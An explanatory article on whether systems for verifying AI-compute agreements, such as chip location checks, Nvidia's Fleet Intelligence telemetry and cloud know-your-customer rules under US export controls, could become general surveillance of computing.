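# Could the systems built to verify AI agreements be used to monitor all computing?

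## What is compute verification, and when does it become surveillance?

Compute verification means checking claims about computing power, or "compute": where the specialized chips used for artificial intelligence (AI) are, who uses them, and for what. Researchers propose it mainly to support international agreements to limit AI development. A country that promised not to build a certain kind of AI system could gain a great deal by building it in secret, so its partners would want evidence that it was keeping its promise.

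A government with evidence of where every powerful chip is and who rents it also knows something about the companies, laboratories and universities renting them. If the checks extended to smaller machines, it would know something about the people who use those too. How far a verification system could turn into general surveillance depends partly on its design and partly on what governments build first. Most of the machinery that exists in December 2026 is used to enforce US limits on AI chip exports rather than to verify AI agreements.

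### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), which were developed from video game chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Engineers call a job running there a workload, and the two kinds relevant here are training and inference. Training produces an AI model. The chips process a huge body of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

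Training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that training compute for leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Lawmakers have also used FLOP to set compute thresholds, above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵.

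Numbers like these matter to an inspector because a computation this large takes too many chips to run in a spare room. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and in practice achieves 40 percent of that. One such chip would need about 69 million hours, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand would need about 290 days, and a hundred thousand would need about a month.

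Heim and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because they are physical goods that a seller can withhold. Anyone can count them and measure their speed. The supply chain is narrow, with some steps controlled by a single company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives much the same list and reports that TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

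Software has none of these properties. A person can copy a model's weights onto a drive and carry them out of the building, or leave with an algorithm in their head. Examining the model itself does not solve the problem, because the Board judges that techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose ones) are too weak to prove much to an outsider. The case for verifying compute is therefore largely that the alternatives are worse. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability.

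### What an agreement would need to check

In verification, a prover must show that it complies, and a verifier checks whether it does. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be the prover for its own data centers and the verifier for the other's. Within one country, the prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things a verifier might want to establish: where the AI chips are, that chips in known places are not being used for a training run above an agreed threshold, and that a finished model being tested is the same one the developer trained or put into use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of things that might be verified is longer and covers more of the work itself, including the data behind a model and even whether an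 industry such as healthcare or finance is using a particular system.

The limit on training runs is the most common example, and Scher and Thiergart describe a method for verifying it that they call compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it, perhaps by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The prover then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In the example above, 10,000 chips supply about 88 million chip-hours in a year. If the verifier can confirm nine-tenths of them, the remainder is enough for roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁶. But eight such data centers could in principle pool their unexplained hours and just exceed the limit. Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, makes this pooling a practical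 worry, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring.

Proposals for gathering the evidence fall under four instruments:

- **Chip tracking** follows AI chips from the factory to their buyers and afterward, through sales records, inspections or signals from the chips themselves.
- **Cloud customer identification** obliges companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are. Banks already have such a duty, under the name know-your-customer (KYC).
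- **Data-center monitoring** collects evidence at the building. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras or power meters, and the machines can supply telemetry, the operating data that they report about themselves, such as temperature and utilization.
- **On-chip mechanisms** are functions in a chip or its firmware (its built-in control software) that report on the chip's use, restrict it or stop it.

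Some verification needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, while most of the technical approaches would take years of research. They stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well too. However, physical access requires the party being inspected to admit foreign officials. A chip that could prove its own general location would make that visit unnecessary, but it would also put a permanent reporting function inside the machine.

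### Telling a check from surveillance

"Surveillance" is a broad term that can include an inspector counting chips under a treaty. The important factors are how much an instrument reveals, to whom, and about how many people. Seven questions cover these factors, and each has a range of possible answers.

| Question | A narrow answer | A broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal where a chip is? | The country | The building and the rack |
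| Does it reveal who uses the chip? | Only the owner of the facility | Every customer by name |
| Does it reveal the amount and type of work? | "Below the threshold" | An hourly record of training and inference |
| Does it reveal the content of the work? | Nothing | Data, code, model weights and users' questions |
| Can it also stop the work? | No | Yes, remotely |
| Who receives the information? | A joint inspectorate with a fixed task | Any agency that asks |
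| How many computers does it cover? | Large facilities on a declared list | All of them |

A verification tool can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. A power meter on a data center reveals nothing about the content of the work, but it may show how much work is done each minute. Cloud customer identification can stay narrow if it applies only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute, and Heim and colleagues argue that in this form it would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. Lowering the rule's threshold could extend it to everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon, without any new technology.

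Unlike the questions about information, the question about stopping work is about power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies confirm the notice before granting access to the machines. This is a reporting system, but the Board adds that it could also support licensing, which would let whoever issues the licenses decide who may train. Heim and colleagues, who favor governing compute, warn that central control over so important a resource invites abuse by officials and companies and could help entrench authoritarian governments.

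Verification differs mainly in coverage from universal surveillance, which monitors everyone, or every computer, without prior suspicion. In a treaty check, the prover normally lists its facilities and the verifier examines only those, so everyone else stays out of view. But a cheater would leave a secret facility off the list, so the verifier needs some reason to believe the list is complete. It can search everywhere, which would be universal surveillance, or it can account for every AI chip that leaves the few factories able to make them and compare the total with the chips in declared facilities. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, partly because secret data centers may be hard to find. If the count is reliable, nobody has to inspect ordinary offices and homes. The pressure to search them returns if large numbers of chips go missing, or if small clusters of ordinary hardware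 become enough for a dangerous system.

Metadata is information about an activity, as distinct from its content. A list of telephone calls is metadata, and a call to a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer can reveal a lot about the caller. Computing leaves similar records. Heim and colleagues explain that data-center operators can see how many chips a customer uses, of which types and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Chips doing inference exchange traffic with users all the time, while chips doing training usually draw on data stored nearby. An observer with these records could therefore infer roughly when a company began a large training run, how big it was, and when the company started serving the result to customers. If a newspaper rented a burst of computing power the week after a leak of documents, an observer could also guess that it was analyzing them, without reading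 the documents.

Heim and colleagues present such indicators as a comparatively noninvasive way to learn about compute use, since cloud companies already hold them. That seems right for ordinary chatbot users, because their activity is combined with that of millions of others in one company's total. It is less reassuring for the company and may be unacceptable to a state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it considers sharpest where disclosing basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Cryptographers and engineers are working on protocols that would prove compliance and reveal little else, but for now, proving only that compute use is below a threshold is much harder than producing a log.

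### Export enforcement and treaty verification

Officials who enforce export controls already look for many of the facts that compute verification would require. The Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the Trump administration has kept its own version of the controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to tighten them, including for chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. To enforce such rules, officials have to find out where chips end up and who is renting them. This is why the Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced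 in the US Congress in 2025, concerns the location of exported chips.

Treaty verification is so far a proposal, and it would work differently from export controls. Under export controls, one government writes the rules and receives the information without the other country's agreement. Those rules do not limit how large a model an American company may train at home. A treaty would bind both countries, so Chinese inspectors, or devices that China trusts, would have to produce evidence about American data centers.

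This makes existing export-control tools hard to convert to treaty verification. A location function that reports to Washington may satisfy the Commerce Department, but Beijing has good reason to suspect that it reports more than location. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that, between rivals, several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together before anyone could be confident that it held no secret "backdoors". Export controls may still help a later treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that they concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is essential. But they also raise a privacy concern, because a government can start using a tool for catching smugglers without the mutual limits that a treaty partner would insist on.

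### What the United States and China said in November 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk at the highest level. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that, according to the White House, a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19.

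China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), includes only one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". It also reports that Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy among the fields for more cooperation. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. That same day, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump had rejected worldwide rules for AI.

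Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

None of these statements contains verification terms, such as a compute threshold, inspectors, chip counts or data exchange. Compute verification could hardly test their one concrete promise, because counting the chips in a data center cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

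## What does chip tracking reveal, and to whom?

US officials want to know where AI chips are because smugglers have taken so many of them to China. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Such figures are rough because researchers have to guess at undetected smuggling. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on December 3, 2026, he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

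A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia often imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for such schemes by checking trade and licensing records, intelligence and industry tips, and by visiting foreign buyers.

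US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate is of little use once someone unpacks the servers. Location verification would produce evidence for as long as the chip is in use, and with its owner's knowledge.

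### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method is ping-based, or delay-based, location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it works in four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
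3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server measures the time between challenge and answer and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The signal travels out and back, so the maximum distance is half the delay multiplied by the signal's speed. Suppose the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, or 1,500 km in that time, so the chip is at most 750 km away. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to 500 km. A cautious verifier would use the 750 km limit, because a cheater could build a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

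The chip uses some of those 5 ms to sign. *AI Compute Governance*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that signing probably takes less than a millisecond. If it took 1 ms, 4 ms would remain for travel, and the limits would fall to 600 km and 400 km. The verifier can safely subtract the signing time only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster.

Congestion, detours and slow equipment all make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a nearby chip may fail to prove that it is close. An owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so a distant chip cannot pass as close unless a nearby device holds its key and answers for it. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal needs at least 13 ms to go there and back. A 5 ms response to a server in Singapore therefore rules out China, but the same response to a server in Hanoi would not, because the Chinese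 border is less than 200 km from the city. Verifiers would want several servers close to the data centers they check, because each response time places the chip within a circle around one server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often cannot get through a data center's walls and that an owner can fake them. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip remotely. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and in-person inspections met all four conditions. Feldgoise told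 Tavenner that the team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

### What a location check misses

Published accuracy figures range from about 20 to 60 miles, or roughly 30 to 100 km. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, gives a median of about 60 miles and considers that enough to identify the country almost every time. But with that median, half the estimates are off by more than 60 miles. Even 20 miles is too coarse near some borders. A circle of that radius around central Singapore includes part of the Malaysian state of Johor, which also has many data centers.

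Knowing only that a chip is within 20 miles of central Singapore reveals little about anyone, but the signature also identifies the chip. An observer with a register of who bought each chip and where the buyer said it would go can match the rough location to a company's name and an exact address. The loss of privacy from location verification therefore depends heavily on the records the verifier can combine with it.

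Even with those records, the verifier would not know who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. An American firm's cloud services might be running on it, or a middleman linked to China might be using it with many others to train a model. The chip would respond to the landmark server equally quickly in both cases. A Chinese company can also rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check because it has not moved.

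The method also works only if the key stays secret. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). A small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by quirks in its hardware instead, and in small tests their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Results from a few chips do not show that it would work on a million, especially if owners were trying to defeat it.

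A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected so that it doesn't respond. But a chip also won't respond if it has broken down, if its owner has switched it off, or if it sits in a secure facility with no internet connection. Someone has to call the owner or visit to find out the reason. CSET therefore values location verification as a source of leads for investigators and a burden on smugglers, and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to its weaknesses.

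### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location checking a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and sponsors of the House version included Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization.

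In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill with later deadlines, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) compares with the original. The deadline for the mechanisms and the reporting rules moved from 180 days to one year, and the deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms moved from one year to two. The March text also let the Commerce Department choose whether to require the stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, which the original would have obliged it to do. Rehman, who is not a lawyer and wants a tougher law, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

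Huizenga then offered a further version in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The text, which Huizenga (2026) filed as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, permits several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- attestations from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
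- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so some data centers might comply without their chips sending a signal. The amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, which leaves out home computers and game consoles. It also does not direct Commerce to apply these requirements to chips inside the United States.

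The March text, as Rehman quotes it, orders Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a requirement to report to the government. In the June text, the rule "may include" one. The trigger for reporting is also broader than the "credible evidence" of 2025. A company would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, once the company had reasonable time to check or repair it. The company would therefore have to report a chip that went long enough without responding, even if nobody suspected smuggling.

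Both texts would also let Commerce create a chip registry. Under Huizenga's amendment, it could record the location and current end user of every covered AI chip that has left the country. It could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. These powers are optional, and Commerce might never use them.

Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The act was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering adding to the defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China.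 The clauses on reporting and record-keeping matter as much for privacy as the vote does.

### Fleet Intelligence: from optional to compulsory

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Installing it would be optional for customers. The software would use the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove its identity.

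That month Nvidia publicly described an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. It presented the service as a maintenance tool to help operators save energy, find overheating machines and replace failing parts, and did not mention smuggling. The company added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This was a sensitive subject because Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips.

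The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. A software agent on each machine sends telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The agent can read the machine's state but cannot change its settings, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can check what it collects. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also performs attestation. Once a day, or on demand, the chip signs measurements of its firmware, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. The older Hopper generation, which includes the widely smuggled H100, can send telemetry but does not support attestation in this service.

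Participation then became less voluntary. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

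An optional maintenance program became a condition of doing business in just under a year, without a vote in Congress. Some customers may not mind. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia reseller with an office in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" but said his company would promise to install the software if that helped customers get approval for their chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

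Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a location check needs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Fleet Intelligence uses telemetry and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be. The table compares the data Nvidia describes with what a ping-based check needs.

| Data | Does Fleet Intelligence collect it? | Does a location check need it? |
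|---|---|---|
| The chip's signed identity | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes |
| Communication delay | Yes, according to EconoTimes | Yes |
| The site where the customer enrolled the machine | Yes | Only to compare with the measured location |
| Firmware, driver and startup settings | Yes | Some of it, to detect tampering |
| Power draw and temperature | Yes | No |
| Utilization and memory traffic | Yes | No |
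| Condition of the links between chips | Yes | No |
| Hardware errors and downtime | Yes | No |

None of this includes the content of the work, but power and utilization records are metadata that can reveal a training run. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that chip operators already track power patterns that could reveal training schedules, so asking for a rough location is a small request. That is a good argument for a separate location check, but it is much weaker when a company has to prove its location by installing a program that also records its power and utilization.

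When Nvidia announced the requirement, it gave no start date, did not list the chips covered, and did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits. It is unclear whether neoclouds may switch off telemetry unrelated to location. In 2025 Nvidia described the data as "customer managed and customizable". If that remains true under the new requirement, a neocloud could in principle share only its chips' identity and location.

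Publishing the agent's code lets a customer see exactly what data leaves the machine, but not how long Nvidia keeps it or who else may see it.

### Companies, governments and the chip registry

The CAIS Action Fund dismisses concerns about government surveillance because companies would hold the location data. The group says agencies would have no live feed under the act, and companies would contact them only after finding credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

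That is one way to run the system. Huizenga's amendment would also let Commerce verify ownership and location however it considers appropriate, keep the registry described above, and compel companies to supply its data. The amendment expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers, and US export law already lets officials demand exporters' records. One purpose of Fleet Intelligence is now to supply evidence to BIS auditors.

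Keeping the records with companies still gives some protection. An official who has to request records must usually say which ones, the request leaves a trail, and the company can object, whereas a government with its own live database could search it at any time without giving a reason. But these protections are procedural, and a new law or regulation can remove them without any change to the chips. They also don't limit how much data is available to request. A more durable protection would be to keep only the chip's identity, the date and whether it was in a permitted country. Nobody could then demand hourly utilization figures, because they would not exist.

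Enforcement creates pressure for a central database. If each owner reports only on its own chips, they can become untraceable when a reseller shuts down, as happens in many smuggling schemes. CSET therefore recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip and keep checking it as chips change hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. For the landmark and reporting servers, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, which would avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia checking up on its own customers. A separate operator would also give the government less direct access to the data, although an operator that needs BIS certification to stay in business may not resist BIS very hard.

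Foreign governments could ask for the data too. A neocloud in Malaysia must obey Malaysian law, and its customers may have privacy rights at home that US officials have no duty to consider. The June amendment requires Commerce to clarify how its rules would work in countries that have privacy laws or laws on keeping data within their borders.

Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. The registry would be a useful start on the chip count a treaty needs. But a registry of American exports would omit the chips in American data centers and those that Chinese companies design and make. China would also have little reason to accept a pass-or-fail result from Nvidia's servers, or landmark readings from a BIS-certified company.

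### Industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. Nvidia did not comment. Engineers had already demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to Transformer. Nvidia now requires a whole class of customers to use its own location tool, which makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible. That doesn't resolve CSET's doubts about whether it can withstand a well-funded smuggler.

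The equipment looks fairly cheap. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update, plus 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that the chips smuggled to China in 2024 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Tracking also means paying people to maintain the registry, investigate silent chips and carry out inspections, and honest customers have to wait while this happens. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

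Keeping foreign customers' trust is the hardest of these problems. If buyers believe that American chips send information to the US government, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even for slower chips. Supporters reply that verification could expand exports, because officials who can check where chips are don't have to block sales to a whole region. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a precedent, a program in which BIS gave advance approval to foreign data centers only if they could show that their chips had stayed in the intended country. Delay-based verification was one accepted way to show this.

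An offer like that gives a customer a reason to accept monitoring, as Rudometkin's company was ready to do, but no reason to trust it. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur can read the agent's code and time the pings, but cannot stop a later US administration from asking for more or using the same channel for something else. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper in favor of the idea, suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips found in restricted places.

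## What do cloud providers learn about their customers, and what must they report?

A location check cannot show who is renting a chip, but the cloud provider that runs the data center is much better placed to find out. It knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and its instruments measure the load on those chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers collect about their customers, drawing on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies. The table is based on its findings. A cluster is a group of linked machines working together.

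| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card number, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
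| Machine measurements | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally can't see it |

Providers use these records to send accurate bills, repair faults, detect fraud and sell more services. They also share some records with other companies, and with governments that make an enforceable request. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers similar machine measurements, so Nvidia may hold its own records on some overseas data centers.

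The customer's identity is the least reliable entry in the table, and most of the rules so far have been about identity.

### From the first proposals to a federal rule

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for large-scale compute. Heim, Egan and other colleagues apply the idea to any customer seeking enough hardware to train a frontier model efficiently. Few customers are that large, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. Banks do this for risky clients and call it "enhanced due diligence". It can mean commissioning an intelligence report on the client's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the client.

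In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, regardless of how much computing they rented. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Neither requirement covered American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include American customers, but only those working on frontier AI.

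Commerce had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting of training runs, but not for the identity checks, which were based on an order about foreign hackers that Trump had signed in January 2021.

Commerce had meanwhile tried another route, the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which its Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 under the outgoing Biden administration. In the rule, the bureau added a "red flag" to its KYC guidance, warning companies to take care when supplying computing power to help certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model whose weights were under export control. To follow that guidance, a provider needed some idea of what its customer was training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally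 rescinded most of the rule, including the category of controlled model weights.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years US export controls hardly applied to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company barred from buying a chip could therefore legally rent the same chip abroad.

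The new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap by regulating the supply of chips instead of the rental of computing power. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

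The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data center in Johor buys chips for local customers and later starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one, until February 17, 2027. BIS will decide each application individually.

The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears to leave out a data center in Virginia that rents chips to the same Chinese company. The January 2024 proposal was aimed at that kind of provider.

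#### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 TPP each. On that basis, the threshold is about 760 GPUs.

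That is a small cluster for frontier AI. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 chips would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not come close to training a frontier model in a reasonable time.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one system.

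It is less clear whether small customers count toward the total. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the threshold applies to each company separately, an operator can ignore anyone renting a few dozen chips. If it applies to all companies combined, 800 customers with one chip each could exceed it, and the operator would have to establish each customer's nationality.

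#### What an operator must find out

Suppose a trading firm in Singapore asks the data center in Johor for 800 GPUs, or about 12.6 million TPP. The operator has to find out where the firm is headquartered, in this case Singapore, and then who ultimately owns it. If the firm belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen, the operator needs a license. If the firm asked for 700 GPUs, or about 11.1 million TPP, the operator would not need a license for this customer alone.

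The bureau also requires "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This goes further than finding the ultimate parent, because it can include investors who own only part of the firm. The rule also covers indirect access, so if the Singapore firm is itself a cloud company that rents the chips to others, the operator has to ask about that firm's customers.

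A company's address is weak evidence of where its chips will end up. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. An operator also can't protect itself by not asking about its customers, because US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts.

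#### Identity or workload?

The duties in the rule's summary concern who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they get. The summary mentions no general duty to log what customers run. However, the rule has an exemption that depends on what they run. Companies may use the chips without a license for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the exemption covers only access used exclusively for this purpose and carries reporting requirements.

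A Chinese social media company could thus rent 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia to recommend videos, but would lose the exemption if it trained a chatbot on them at night. Someone has to be able to tell these uses apart, and the operator could either accept the customer's word or monitor how the chips are used. A careful operator has a good reason to monitor them if it could otherwise lose its supply of chips.

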